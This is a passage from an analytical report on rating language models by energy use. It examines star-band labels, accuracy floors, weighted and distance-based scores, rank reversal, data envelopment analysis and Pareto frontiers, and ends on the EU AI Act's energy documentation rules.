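In February 2025, energy use in the smallest text class ranged from 1.31 Wh per 1,000 queries (distilgpt2) to 28.74 Wh (Microsoft's phi-4), so each of the five star bands was (28.74 − 1.31) / 5 = 5.49 Wh wide. A model got five stars up to 6.80 Wh, four up to 12.28, three up to 17.77, two up to 23.25 and one above that. All of the class's star ratings on the AI Energy Score leaderboard that month fit these bands. The documentation also says that the lowest 20% of models get five stars, but that rule would set the bands by number of models rather than by width.

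Distilgpt2, a compressed version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, writes poor text by current standards, but it gets five stars because it used the least energy. Phi-4 can do far more and gets one star because it used the most.

Stars from different classes aren't comparable. QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger model that needs a data-centre GPU, has five stars even though it uses 54.56 Wh, nearly twice as much energy as phi-4. A model's rating can also change with its mode. SmolLM3-3B has five stars without its reasoning mode and one star with it.

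### One model can move the bands

In December 2025, the project tested twelve more models in the smallest text class. Their energy use ranged from 4.20 Wh to 81.82 Wh, so each star band was (81.82 − 4.20) / 5 = 15.52 Wh wide, almost three times as wide as in February. The five-star band reached 19.72 Wh and the four-star band 35.25 Wh. Gemma-3-4B, at 34.39 Wh, got four stars.

The bands are wide because of one model, IBM's Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, which used 81.82 Wh, more than twice as much as any other model in the group. It got one star, and the other eleven models got four or five. Without Granite, the bands would be 6.04 Wh wide and Gemma-3-4B would drop from four stars to one, because it would then have the highest energy use. Eight other models would also lose at least one star, although their energy use would be the same.

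Granite's H100 result may reflect the test more than the model. In the iPhone measurements by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a compressed Granite-4.0-H-Tiny drew 8.5 W for 29.2 seconds, or 248 J per query, less than any other model they ran on the phone. Compressed Gemma-3-4B used 295 J. Granite has an unusual design, so it could have done worse on the H100 because the software there runs it poorly. If so, its result raised nine other models' ratings by accident.

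The documentation says that the project recalculates old ratings with every update, about twice a year. The leaderboard, however, still shows February's stars for February's models. The last column in this table shows how many stars each model would have if all the models from both dates shared one set of bands:

| Model | Tested | Energy (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Stars shown | Stars with shared bands |
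| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distilgpt2 | February 2025 | 1.31 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | February 2025 | 17.38 | 3 | 5 |
| aya-23-8B | February 2025 | 17.82 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | December 2025 | 18.42 | 5 | 4 |
| phi-4 | February 2025 | 28.74 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | December 2025 | 34.39 | 4 | 3 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | December 2025 | 81.82 | 1 | 1 |

A buyer who chose Gemma-3-4B over phi-4 because of its stars would use 20% more energy, not less. Using shared bands puts the stars in the right order, but the underlying figures may not be comparable. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a further-trained version of phi-4 with the same number of parameters, yet with its reasoning mode off it used 36% less energy. The most likely explanation is that the test software or settings changed between the two dates. In that case the project would have to retest the old models, which its documentation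 rules out.

Other ways of setting the bands would reduce the influence of one extreme model. The US Energy Star programme rates a commercial building by its percentile among similar buildings, after adjusting for how people use it, and *EnergyStar++* (2019) explains that a score of 75 or more qualifies for certification. Adding one extreme building hardly changes the other percentiles. Hugging Face's *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models*, an earlier plan for the AI Energy Score, proposed using the average and deviations for each task. Those ratings would still have been sensitive to Granite. Gemma-3-4B is 0.6 standard deviations above the December average with Granite in the group and about two above it without. Bands based on equal ratios of energy instead of equal differences would do better, with Gemma-3-4B getting two stars with Granite in the group and one without.

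Fischer and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring each model against one reference model, which has an index of 1 on every measure. A model that is 20% more accurate than the reference gets an accuracy index of 1.2. Experts choose the reference and the limits for each grade, so a new model doesn't change the other models' grades until the experts update the reference. The results still depend on the experts' choices, but everyone can see when those choices change.

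### The case for a simple label

The AI Energy Score project chose stars because people already know them and can use them to compare models quickly. Unlike a frontier plot, a label fits on a product page or in a purchase contract. The project suggests that companies ask vendors for a score or an equivalent rating in their calls for tenders, and that they include a contract clause under which a vendor that doesn't disclose one may be in breach. It also suggests that lawmakers could require a minimum rating for models that run around the clock or have many users.

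Star labels could be very useful even if the ratings are crude. Companies that sell closed models rarely publish energy figures, and buyers who demand a star rating give them a reason to measure. The project offers a sealed software container so that these companies can run the test without revealing the model. The label also lists the watt-hours, task, hardware and date, so readers can ignore the stars and use the energy figure.

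The project's documentation advises users to consider accuracy, speed and response time alongside the stars, which the project doesn't present as a measure of quality. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) similarly warns buyers to treat an energy rating as one consideration among several, not as a ranking of model quality. It calls for companies to publish independently checked energy ratings for each task, and cites star ratings as an easily understood example to follow.

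That advice is right, but the format makes it harder to follow. The sample tender text gives priority to vendors that reduce energy use and doesn't mention accuracy. Tenders usually also specify what the system has to do, and a vendor that offered distilgpt2 would fail that requirement. The label is therefore safer in a process that already has a quality requirement than for someone who picks a model from the leaderboard without one.

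### A label with an accuracy floor

The label could include the quality requirement. Its issuer would set a minimum accuracy for the task, leave models below it unrated, and award stars to the rest based on their energy use.

On the medical test, five equal bands over all 13 models would give five stars to six of them, including Gemma-3-270M and Gemma-3-1B, which do little better than guessing. With an accuracy floor of 60%, six models qualify, using 22 to 77 Wh. Llama-3.2-3B gets five stars, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B get four, and Qwen3-14B gets one.

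*The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* defines a Green AI Score that gives 100 to the model with the lowest energy per successful task and lower scores to the others, subject to a minimum quality requirement. The data from 16,270 trials were complete enough to score only two models, and the scores are provisional because the energy figures are estimates.

An accuracy floor makes the label depend on small differences near the cut-off. Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.87%, with a standard error of about one point, so a new set of questions would put it below 60% roughly one time in five. If it were excluded, the bands would start at 38 Wh and Llama-3.1-8B would move up from four stars to five. Fixed limits in watt-hours would stop one model's result from changing another's stars, but the issuer would need to revise them as hardware improves.

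The harder problem is that no single accuracy floor suits every use. A 60% floor might be enough for a student's revision tool but would be far too low for a hospital. An issuer could publish a separate winner for each floor. On the medical test, the winners would be the four models on the Pareto frontier.

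## Weighted, distance-based and peer-relative scores

Picking a winner for each accuracy floor doesn't give an overall ranking, which some people need. Researchers have proposed several formulas that combine accuracy and energy into one score. Some take a weighted sum of the two, some measure a model's distance from an ideal point, and others rate each model against its peers.

### Why some researchers want a score

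In *Smart but Costly?*, Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025) compared 22 open models that write code and gave three reasons for reporting more than a Pareto frontier. A frontier leaves out the dominated models. Without a function that combines accuracy and energy use, users can't compare the models on the plot. Frontier models can also differ a lot in overall merit, because the frontier treats a model that is excellent on one measure and terrible on the other the same as a balanced one.

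Sudhi and colleagues also worry that people will choose only from the frontier and overlook good models just behind it, such as Qwen3-4B.

A single score is also practical because leaderboards sort models by one column, and software that selects models automatically needs a quantity to maximise. Santosh and colleagues offer their score for cases where someone needs a single ranking, and they publish the plot of accuracy against carbon alongside it.

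Dominance ranks some pairs of models, so the complaint that points are hard to compare is slightly overstated. Sudhi and colleagues find it difficult to compare Qwen3-1.7B with Llama-3.2-3B from the frontier, but Llama dominates because it is six points more accurate and uses 1 Wh less. However, dominance leaves 61 of the 78 pairs in the medical table unranked. A score can rank those pairs only by adding an exchange rate between accuracy and energy, whether or not its designers state one.

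### Weighted sums

The score from Santosh and colleagues, SCAS (scalar carbon-aware score), is the simplest of these formulas:

SCAS = α × accuracy' + (1 − α) × (1 − carbon')

The marks indicate min-max normalisation, which rescales values so that the lowest in the compared set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight α is between 0 and 1 and defaults to 0.5. Santosh and colleagues use a fixed carbon intensity, which cancels out in the rescaling, so the formula gives the same result with energy in place of carbon.

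In the table of 13 medical models, accuracy runs from 24.89% to 74.73% and energy from 12 to 77 Wh. Llama-3.2-3B has a rescaled accuracy of (60.87 − 24.89) / 49.84 = 0.722 and a rescaled energy of (22 − 12) / 65 = 0.154. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.722 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.154) = 0.784, the highest in the table. Llama-3.1-8B comes second with 0.748.

Equal weights sound neutral, but they make the whole range of accuracy in the set worth the same as the whole range of energy. The implied exchange rate is

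λ = (1 − α) / α × (accuracy range / energy range)

which is 49.84 / 65 = 0.77 points per watt-hour here. With about 3,800 to 4,900 questions in the test, a user with this exchange rate would accept roughly 30 to 37 more wrong medical answers to save 1 Wh. At the electricity price and PUE assumed earlier, 1 Wh costs about 0.03 cents. Few clinics would agree to that if someone put it to them in those terms.

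The top-scoring model also depends on α, the weight on accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B scores highest when α is below 0.28, Llama-3.2-3B from 0.28 to 0.58, Llama-3.1-8B from 0.58 to 0.85, and Qwen3-14B above 0.85. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore changes the recommendation.

Yang and colleagues proposed a similar score for their 1,200 image classifiers:

score = 100 − (W × E / N + (1 − W) × (100 − A))

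E is the model's energy use, A its accuracy in per cent, N the highest energy use in the set and W the weight on energy. The score is described as a weighted Manhattan distance, which adds the weighted horizontal and vertical distances from an ideal model with 100% accuracy and no energy use. Like SCAS, it is a weighted sum, but it measures accuracy from a fixed ideal instead of from the best model tested.

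The two terms in the printed formula are on different scales. E / N runs from 0 to 1, while 100 − A can run from 0 to 100, so at W = 0.5 the entire range of energy counts for no more than one point of accuracy, and Qwen3-14B wins on the medical table. Yang and colleagues say that dividing by N puts the two terms in the same range, so they probably meant E / N as a percentage, in which case Llama-3.2-3B wins. Their web application handles the choice of weight well, because users can set W and minimum requirements and see the score as contour lines behind the plotted models.

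A formula can also depend on the unit of energy. Nijkamp, Sallou and colleagues (2024), in *Green AI in Action*, used one to choose models for DocQMiner, a Deloitte system that extracts information from contracts by combining the predictions of several models. They rated each combination of models by

β × F1^α / log₁₀(C)

where F1 is an accuracy score, C is power consumption (they substituted processor use) and α and β are constants. The score helped them find much cheaper combinations. Their strategy of choosing one subset of models for all questions went from 62% of the full system's energy to 14%, without a substantial loss of accuracy.

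However, changing the unit of C adds a constant to its logarithm, which changes the ranking. With α = 1, Llama-3.2-3B scores highest among the medical models when energy is in watt-hours, but Qwen3-14B scores highest when it is in joules. In kilowatt-hours, every score is negative.

### A rank reversal

Suppose that someone tests a fourteenth model on the medical questions, and it gets 78% right using 300 Wh. No other model's accuracy or energy changes, but their SCAS values do:

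| Model | Score among 13 models | Rank | Score among 14 models | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 1 | 0.821 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.748 | 2 | 0.876 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 3 | 0.863 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.574 | 8 | 0.833 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.500 | 11 | 0.856 | 3 |
| New model | | | 0.500 | 13 |

Adding one model drops Llama-3.2-3B from first place to fifth and raises Qwen3-14B from eleventh to third. This is a rank reversal, in which adding or removing one model makes two others swap places. The new model widens the energy range from 65 to 288 Wh, so the implied exchange rate falls from 0.77 to 0.18 accuracy points per watt-hour. The two Llamas tie at a rate of 0.54, so this drop reverses their order.

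By contrast, the new model joins the frontier as its most accurate member, and the four old members stay on it, because a model that uses more energy than all the others can't dominate any of them.

Adding a poor model can also change the order of the others. *PEJWAK* (2026), which tests a method for ranking options on several criteria, adds an option that is worse than every original one on all five criteria. When scores are normalised using the current set of options, three pairs of the original options swap places. In the medical table, adding a model that gets 20% right using 300 Wh moves Llama-3.1-8B ahead of Llama-3.2-3B, by 0.908 to 0.856. A new model with accuracy in the middle of the table could reverse the two using as little as 104 Wh.

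Decision theorists have long known about rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who found it in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that scores options by comparing them in pairs. Rank reversal can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third that nobody picks. According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), virtually every multi-criteria decision method allows some form of rank reversal.

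Saaty and Vargas defended reversals on the grounds that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision, which is sometimes true. A new model that reached 78% accuracy with 30 Wh would be a good reason to rethink which models are worth running. But a new model that uses 300 Wh doesn't make Llama-3.1-8B's extra nine points of accuracy more valuable to a clinic, or its extra 16 Wh less important.

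*PEJWAK* prevents these reversals by fixing the normalisation bounds in advance, so each option's score doesn't depend on the others. For the medical test, the bounds could be 25% to 100% for accuracy and 0 to 100 Wh for energy. With equal weights, one watt-hour is then worth 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, and Llama-3.2-3B wins whichever other models are in the table, unless a better one is added. With an upper bound of 200 Wh, the rate is 0.375 and Llama-3.1-8B wins. The score's author therefore still has to choose an exchange rate between accuracy and energy, and it would be simpler to state that rate directly.

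### Circles around an ideal model

Mehditabar and colleagues built two ratings into a benchmark, BRACE. They tested 22 models on 150 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and on summarising 500 pieces of code from CodeXGLUE. They measured processor, memory and GPU energy three times for each combination of model and task.

CIRC (Concentric Incremental Rating Circles) rescales accuracy and energy by min-max normalisation and measures the straight-line distance from the ideal point, which has the best accuracy and the lowest energy in the set:

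distance = √((1 − accuracy')² + (energy')²)

The largest possible distance is √2, or 1.41. Five circles around the ideal point, with radii that grow in steps of 0.28, divide the plot into ratings from 5 for models in the smallest circle to 1 for those in the outermost ring. Mehditabar and colleagues chose this distance as a compromise between an ordinary average, which hardly penalises a model that is very poor on one measure, and a harmonic mean, which penalises it too heavily because the lower value dominates.

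CIRC addresses the complaint about excluded models. When Sudhi and colleagues applied it to their 26 medical entries, Qwen3-4B, which is off the frontier, got a rating of 4, the same as Llama-3.1-8B. But a model that is the most accurate and also uses the most energy is always at a distance of exactly 1, so it gets a 2 however accurate it is. The least accurate model also gets a 2 if it uses the least energy. In the medical results, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, with 81.03% accuracy, and the original Gemma-3-270M, which does no better than guessing, both get a 2, at distances of 1.000 and 1.001.

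CIRC is also subject to rank reversal. *A VIKOR and TOPSIS focused reanalysis of the MADM methods* (2020) found reversals in TOPSIS, the distance method on which CIRC builds, when the worst option was removed from a set. None of the 13 original medical models gets a 5, and Llama-3.2-3B is closest to the ideal at 0.32. Adding the 300 Wh model gives five models a 5. Qwen3-14B rises from 2 to 5, while Llama-3.2-3B stays at 4.

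Mehditabar and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to recalculate the ratings if a new model fell outside the existing range. To test how much this matters, they removed each of the 22 models in turn, and the CIRC ratings on LiveCodeBench moved by only 0.024 on average. Each removal leaves 21 models, so the tests cover 462 ratings, and an average of 0.024 means about 11 of them changed by one step. Recalculating from the published values shows that removing Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct alone changes about ten ratings. It was by far the most accurate model, so the accuracy scale shrinks by 42% without it. The ratings are stable unless someone adds or removes a model at the edge of the set, which includes any new model that sets a record.

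### Accuracy compared with a trend

The other BRACE rating, OTER (Observation to Expectation Rating), compares each model with what is typical for its energy use. It works in four steps:

1. Rescale accuracy and energy efficiency to run from 0 to 1, where efficiency is 1 minus the rescaled energy.
2. Remove outliers and fit a smooth curve that gives the expected accuracy at each level of efficiency. The curve has to slope downwards, so it expects less accuracy from more efficient models.
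3. Divide each model's actual accuracy by the expected accuracy.
4. Split the range between the lowest and highest ratios into five equal bands, and rate the models from 1 to 5.

Because the slope is downward, a model that beats another on both measures always has a higher ratio. OTER can also account for the difficulty of the task. On CodeXGLUE, most models had middling accuracy at every level of energy use, so OTER treats high accuracy as a rare achievement. Granite-8B, the most accurate model but nearly the least efficient, scored 5 under OTER and 2 under CIRC.

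The two ratings differ because they use different exchange rates between accuracy and energy, and neither rate comes from a user. OTER's curve shows only how accuracy and energy vary together among the models tested, though Mehditabar and colleagues describe it as learning the acceptable trade-off from the data. If most developers release wasteful models, the curve will make waste look normal. The ratings were very similar across 358 combinations of settings for the fit (average rank correlation 0.985), so the method is robust to its technical settings, but this doesn't show that anyone would want to trade accuracy for energy at the rate it implies.

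The equal bands cause the same problem as in the AI Energy Score. On LiveCodeBench, Seed-Coder's ratio was so much higher than the others' that 14 of the 22 models fell into the lowest band.

### Data envelopment analysis

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) is a way of rating organisations, such as banks or hospitals, by how well they turn inputs into outputs. Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano (2025), in *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR*, set out the main versions. For a model with energy e and accuracy a, the method looks for the smallest number θ such that

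sum of (share × energy) over all models ≤ θ × e

sum of (share × accuracy) over all models ≥ a

In other words, it builds a blend of the tested models that is at least as accurate as the model in question and uses as little energy as possible. The score θ is the blend's energy divided by the model's own, so 1 is the best score. The versions of DEA differ in which shares they allow:

| Model | Any shares of 0 or more | Shares that add up to 1 | One model only |
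| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The version that allows any shares assumes that twice the energy buys twice the output. It compares Qwen3-14B with an imaginary model, Llama-3.2-1B scaled up by a factor of 1.84, which reaches 74.73% accuracy with 22 Wh. Running Llama-3.2-1B 1.84 times would not give 75% accuracy, though the assumption might make sense for a factory. With one input and one output, this version reproduces the ratio of accuracy to energy.

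If the shares add up to 1, they describe a random mix of models that users can run, and the resulting frontier is the convex hull. *CP-Agent* (2026) applies this version to systems for competitive programming, with cost per problem as the only input and the share of problems solved as the only output. However, *Extending the Measurement of Composite Indicators Towards a Non-convex Approach* (2023) points out that this version can mark a model as inefficient even though no single model dominates it. For example, the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B would score only 0.68, although it is on the Pareto frontier of the 26 medical entries.

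### When the score rates the data centre

Jegham and colleagues used a variant of DEA called cross-efficiency to rate the eco-efficiency of commercial LLMs. The output was a composite index of benchmark results, and the inputs were energy per query, PUE, two measures of water use and carbon intensity. Ordinary DEA rates each model using the input weights that give it the highest score. Cross-efficiency also rates each model using the weights that give its competitors their highest scores, which makes it harder to get a high score by excelling on one input.

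Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 0.886, and DeepSeek-R1 came last with 0.058. But four of the five inputs describe the data centre:

| Input | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy for a medium-length prompt (Wh) | 2.78 | 29.0 | 10.4 |
| PUE | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.1 |
| Water used on site (litres per kWh) | 0.18 | 1.20 | 6.7 |
| Water used to generate the electricity (litres per kWh) | 3.142 | 6.016 | 1.9 |
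| Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | 385 | 600 | 1.6 |

On these figures, DeepSeek-R1 should score lower than Claude because it used about ten times as much energy. The rest of the gap comes mostly from differences between data centres. Jegham and colleagues assumed that Claude ran on Amazon's servers and DeepSeek-R1 in DeepSeek's own data centres, for which they used Chinese national averages. If the weights counted only on-site water, a model in DeepSeek's data centres would score 0.18 / 1.20 = 15% of what the same model would score on Amazon's servers. The score also counts PUE twice, because the energy estimates already include it.

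Other models' scores suggest that the host strongly affects the result. DeepSeek-V3 used a third as much energy as DeepSeek-R1 on medium-length prompts but scored almost the same, 0.060. Llama-3.1-405B, which the paper places on Amazon's servers, used 6.9 Wh, compared with 9.1 Wh for DeepSeek-V3. The paper reports that the Llama models' scores clustered near 0.5. An eightfold difference in score is hard to explain by a difference of a third in energy, especially since the paper describes DeepSeek's benchmark results as strong.

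The data centres' water use and electricity grid are relevant to someone choosing between Anthropic's service and DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek's models can also be downloaded, and a company that ran DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's servers would change all four data-centre inputs without changing the model. Treating carbon intensity as a separate input is also odd, because its effect depends on how much electricity the model uses. Multiplying the two gives emissions per query, which Jegham and colleagues calculate elsewhere in the study.

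### How far a model is from the frontier

The last column of the DEA table needs no weights, no bounds and no blends. It is

efficiency = least energy of any model with at least the same accuracy / the model's own energy

Economists call this Farrell input efficiency on a free disposal hull, as *Kolm-Pollack Form, Translation Homotheticity and Tropical Limit of Production Technologies* (2024) explains. "Free disposal" means that a user can always waste energy or accuracy, so a model that does better than required still qualifies. A natural companion is the accuracy gap, which is the best accuracy any model achieves with no more energy, minus the model's own accuracy. For the nine models off the frontier:

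| Model | Efficiency | Accuracy gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.00 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.96 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.85 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.80 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.52 | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.48 | 14.4 |

This supplies most of what Sudhi and colleagues found missing. Without losing accuracy, someone using Qwen3-4B could save at most 5% of the energy by switching models, and someone using Gemma-2-9B could save 37%. Both columns are necessary because Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-270M look respectable on efficiency alone. Hardly any model uses less energy than they do, but other models are far more accurate for the same energy.

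Adding the 300 Wh model doesn't change any number in the table. A new model can lower another model's efficiency only by matching its accuracy with less energy than any model already tested. This can still make two excluded models swap ranks. For example, a model that scored 70% with 30 Wh would lower Qwen3-4B's efficiency to 0.75, below Gemma-2-2B's. The new order would reflect a real change, because users of Qwen3-4B would have a much better alternative.

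Small errors in accuracy can change the efficiency figure a lot. Gemma-2-9B scores 0.63 only because Llama-3.1-8B was half a point more accurate. If Gemma were ahead on another set of questions, the only other model at least as accurate would be Qwen3-14B, which uses more energy, so Gemma's efficiency would jump to 1. Applying a tolerance to accuracy before calculating the figure makes such jumps less likely.

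The measure also cannot rank the four models on the frontier, because they all score 1. Ranking them requires an exchange rate between accuracy and energy, so any answer to this part of the objection from Mehditabar and colleagues must use one.

### Hypervolume

Sometimes the question is about a whole frontier, for instance whether one company's models offer better trade-offs than another's. The hypervolume is the area of the plot that a frontier dominates, up to a reference point with high energy and low accuracy. If the frontier models, sorted by energy, have energies e₁, e₂, … and accuracies a₁, a₂, …, it is the sum of

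(eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) × (aᵢ − reference accuracy)

where the reference energy takes the place of the next model's energy for the last model. With a reference point of 100 Wh and 25% accuracy, which is about what guessing achieves, the four medical frontier models cover 3,614 units out of a possible 7,500. Including the fine-tuned models raises the area to 3,856, so fine-tuning improved the frontier by about 7%.

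Hypervolume respects dominance between sets. If one set of models dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume, as *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) explains. When neither set dominates the other, the result can depend on the reference point:

| Reference energy | Llama models | Qwen3 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 Wh | 3,495 | 3,286 |
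| 200 Wh | 7,954 | 8,259 |

This is because dividing each area by the reference energy gives the average accuracy gain over the 25% baseline for users whose energy budgets are spread evenly between zero and the reference energy. Moving the reference point to 200 Wh adds users with large budgets, who benefit from Qwen3-14B. The switch happens at about 141 Wh.

Researchers who design search algorithms routinely use hypervolume and have conventions for setting the reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) puts it a tenth of the range beyond the worst values on the frontier. *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) suggests values that would be unacceptable on each measure. The second method is better for comparing models over time because the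 reference point stays the same when the frontier moves. *R2 v2* (2024) warns that a very distant reference point gives too much influence to the models at the ends of the frontier, while a close one excludes some models. Hypervolume is therefore useful for tracking progress on a fixed test with a fixed reference point, but it doesn't identify which model a user should run.

### When to use a stated weight

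A weighted score is legitimate when someone is responsible for choosing the weight. A hospital that has decided how much a wrong answer costs can convert accuracy and energy into money and rank every model, including those off the frontier. A company can put a scoring formula in a call for tenders, since it will pay for the electricity and bear the consequences of mistakes. Software that routes questions between models needs a weight, which its operator is responsible for setting.

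A public leaderboard has no single decision-maker to choose the weight between accuracy and energy use. Its readers range from students to hospitals, and a default weight of 0.5 gives them all the same exchange rate between the two, determined by the spread of models in the table. It is better to let readers set the weight, as Yang and colleagues do, or to publish the raw figures with each model's distance from the frontier.

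Anyone who uses a weight should state it in points of accuracy per watt-hour, for a named task, and fix it before seeing the results. The score shouldn't depend on the lowest and highest values in the set, and a model's rating shouldn't include figures for the data centre. It also helps to publish the range of weights over which the winner stays the same, so that readers whose own weight is outside it know the recommendation doesn't apply. For Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions, that range is 0.13 to 0.54 points per watt-hour for the full test.

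## The argument for reporting frontiers, premise by premise

Leaving the exchange rate to the reader is one step in a longer argument for publishing frontiers, which has six premises:

1. Energy use matters enough to report it for each model.
2. Price and speed don't already carry the information.
3. Researchers can get usable energy figures.
4. Users would trade accuracy for energy at different rates, and nobody has the authority to set one rate for everyone.
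5. A report should therefore keep every model that some reasonable user might choose and drop the rest, which leaves the Pareto frontier.
6. Such reports change which models people use or build.

Someone who accepts that energy figures are worth publishing can still prefer a single score to a frontier if they reject the claim about exchange rates. If they reject only the last premise, they can conclude that frontiers are accurate but pointless.

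### Energy use matters enough to report

The obvious objection is that a single query uses very little energy. Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt is 0.24 Wh. At that rate, 20 prompts a day use about 1.8 kWh a year, as much as an average US home uses in an hour and a half. Energy is a poor reason to change models for someone who asks a chatbot short questions.

Agents, which work through many steps on their own, use far more energy than chats. In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group published a method for estimating the energy use of closed models. It found that a typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much. For the same task, the choice of model could change energy use more than 30-fold. In the estimates by Fowler and colleagues, Kimi K3 uses about 725 Wh more per task than DeepSeek V4 Flash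 and is four points more accurate. An office worker who ran ten such tasks on each of 250 working days with Kimi K3 instead of DeepSeek V4 Flash would use about 1,800 kWh more a year, as much electricity as a US home uses in two months.

The totals are also growing. According to *Measuring what matters* (2025), a report by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, data centres' electricity use grew by 12% a year from 2017 to 2023, nearly doubling in six years. The German regulator's *Energy and resource efficiency* cites an estimate that data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of global electricity demand in 2024, and a forecast that their demand will double by 2030. These figures cover all computing in data centres, not just AI, and 1.5% is a modest share of the world's electricity. But the premise holds even if AI isn't one of the largest users, as long as a model's energy use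 is worth the effort of measuring. A researcher already running a benchmark on a GPU can measure it by reading the power sensor.

Another objection is that we should measure training instead of inference, because training may use more energy. Schwartz and colleagues sensibly point out that the choice depends on the activity. Researchers developing a model train many variants and run each one briefly, so efficient training saves them the most, while a company serving the public gains more from efficient inference.

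Training energy also can't simply go on the same axis and should be reported in a separate column. Its share per prompt depends on how many prompts the model ends up answering, which nobody knows at release. If training a model took 50 GWh, that would be 0.5 Wh per prompt over 100 billion prompts, twice Google's figure for answering one, but only 0.05 Wh over a trillion. For a user choosing between two existing models, the training energy is already spent, and the choice affects training energy only by encouraging the developer to train a successor.

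Leaving out hardware manufacture affects the ranking less. A model that keeps a chip busy twice as long uses up twice as much of the chip's working life and, on the same type of chip, usually about twice as much electricity. Adding manufacturing emissions would therefore raise every model's total but seldom change the order.

The premise holds for agents, organisations that process large volumes, and companies that choose a default model for millions of people, but not for an individual with a few short questions, who can ignore energy use without doing much harm.

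### Price and speed don't already carry the information

Buyers who minimise cost don't necessarily minimise energy use. The price of a token has to cover the electricity, but electricity is a tiny part of what they pay for. At $0.20 per kWh, a 0.24 Wh prompt uses about $0.00005 of electricity, and subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee see no price per answer.

In estimates by Fowler and colleagues, price exaggerated the energy gap between two models. Price can also put models in the wrong order. Sustainable AI Group found that the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five head-to-head comparisons. That is much better than chance and similar to the error rate Yang and Armour found when they ranked models by the number of tokens they generated. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the energy estimates. The one-in-five figure also doesn't separate out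 pairs of models that use nearly the same energy, for which a wrong order matters little.

Speed is a good guide to energy use on a single machine under a fixed load, where a model that takes twice as long usually uses about twice as much energy. But users of a commercial service don't know the machine or the load. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, a phone took far longer per query than a workstation card but used less energy. Large batches also save energy but slow down answers, so a company can make its service faster by using smaller batches and more electricity.

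A buyer with no energy figures should therefore use price, not speed, as a first guess at energy use. Price is a fair guide, but it can't replace a measurement when one is available.

### Usable energy figures exist

This premise is well supported for open models. Their energy rankings hardly change from one machine to another, so anyone with a suitable GPU can produce a ranking that others can use. But the most capable models are closed, and outsiders can only estimate how much energy they use. Sustainable AI Group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models and projected the results onto closed ones, calibrating them against the few figures that providers have disclosed. Its Gemini estimate starts from Google's published figure, so it can't be used to check that figure.

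A frontier can still be informative when an energy figure is missing. Barring ties, the most accurate model is on the frontier however much energy it uses, so its energy figure affects only which other models it dominates. Suppose a closed model scores 90% and uses an estimated 1 to 5 Wh per task, while three open models score 80% with 0.5 Wh, 85% with 2 Wh and 88% with 6 Wh. The 80% model stays on the frontier because it uses less than 1 Wh, and the 88% model drops off because it uses more than 5 Wh. The 85% model is uncertain because its 2 Wh falls within the estimated range. A report can show the closed model as a horizontal bar and mark the 85% model as undecided.

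Without a real figure for energy use, the frontier can't show how much energy the last few points of accuracy take, which is what most readers want to know about the best models. Readers might expect two sets of rules to supply that figure.

#### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. *Annex XI* (2024) requires this documentation to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources they used.

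That wording is broad enough to include inference. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to meet the Act's requirements, is narrower. In its *Model Documentation Form*, developers give training energy in megawatt-hours, or write "N/A" if they can't estimate it because a computing or hardware supplier hasn't given them critical information. For inference, they give the number of floating-point operations for a task such as generating 100,000 tokens, and name the hardware. The form has no entry for inference energy. Researchers could estimate it from the operations, but such estimates can fall far short of the measured energy.

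The public wouldn't see the entries anyway. They go to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities only when the AI Office requests them, and both have to keep trade secrets confidential. The Green Software Foundation, which promotes software with lower emissions, criticises the Act on these grounds. It also objects that the Act has no standard method of measurement and ignores the emissions from making hardware.

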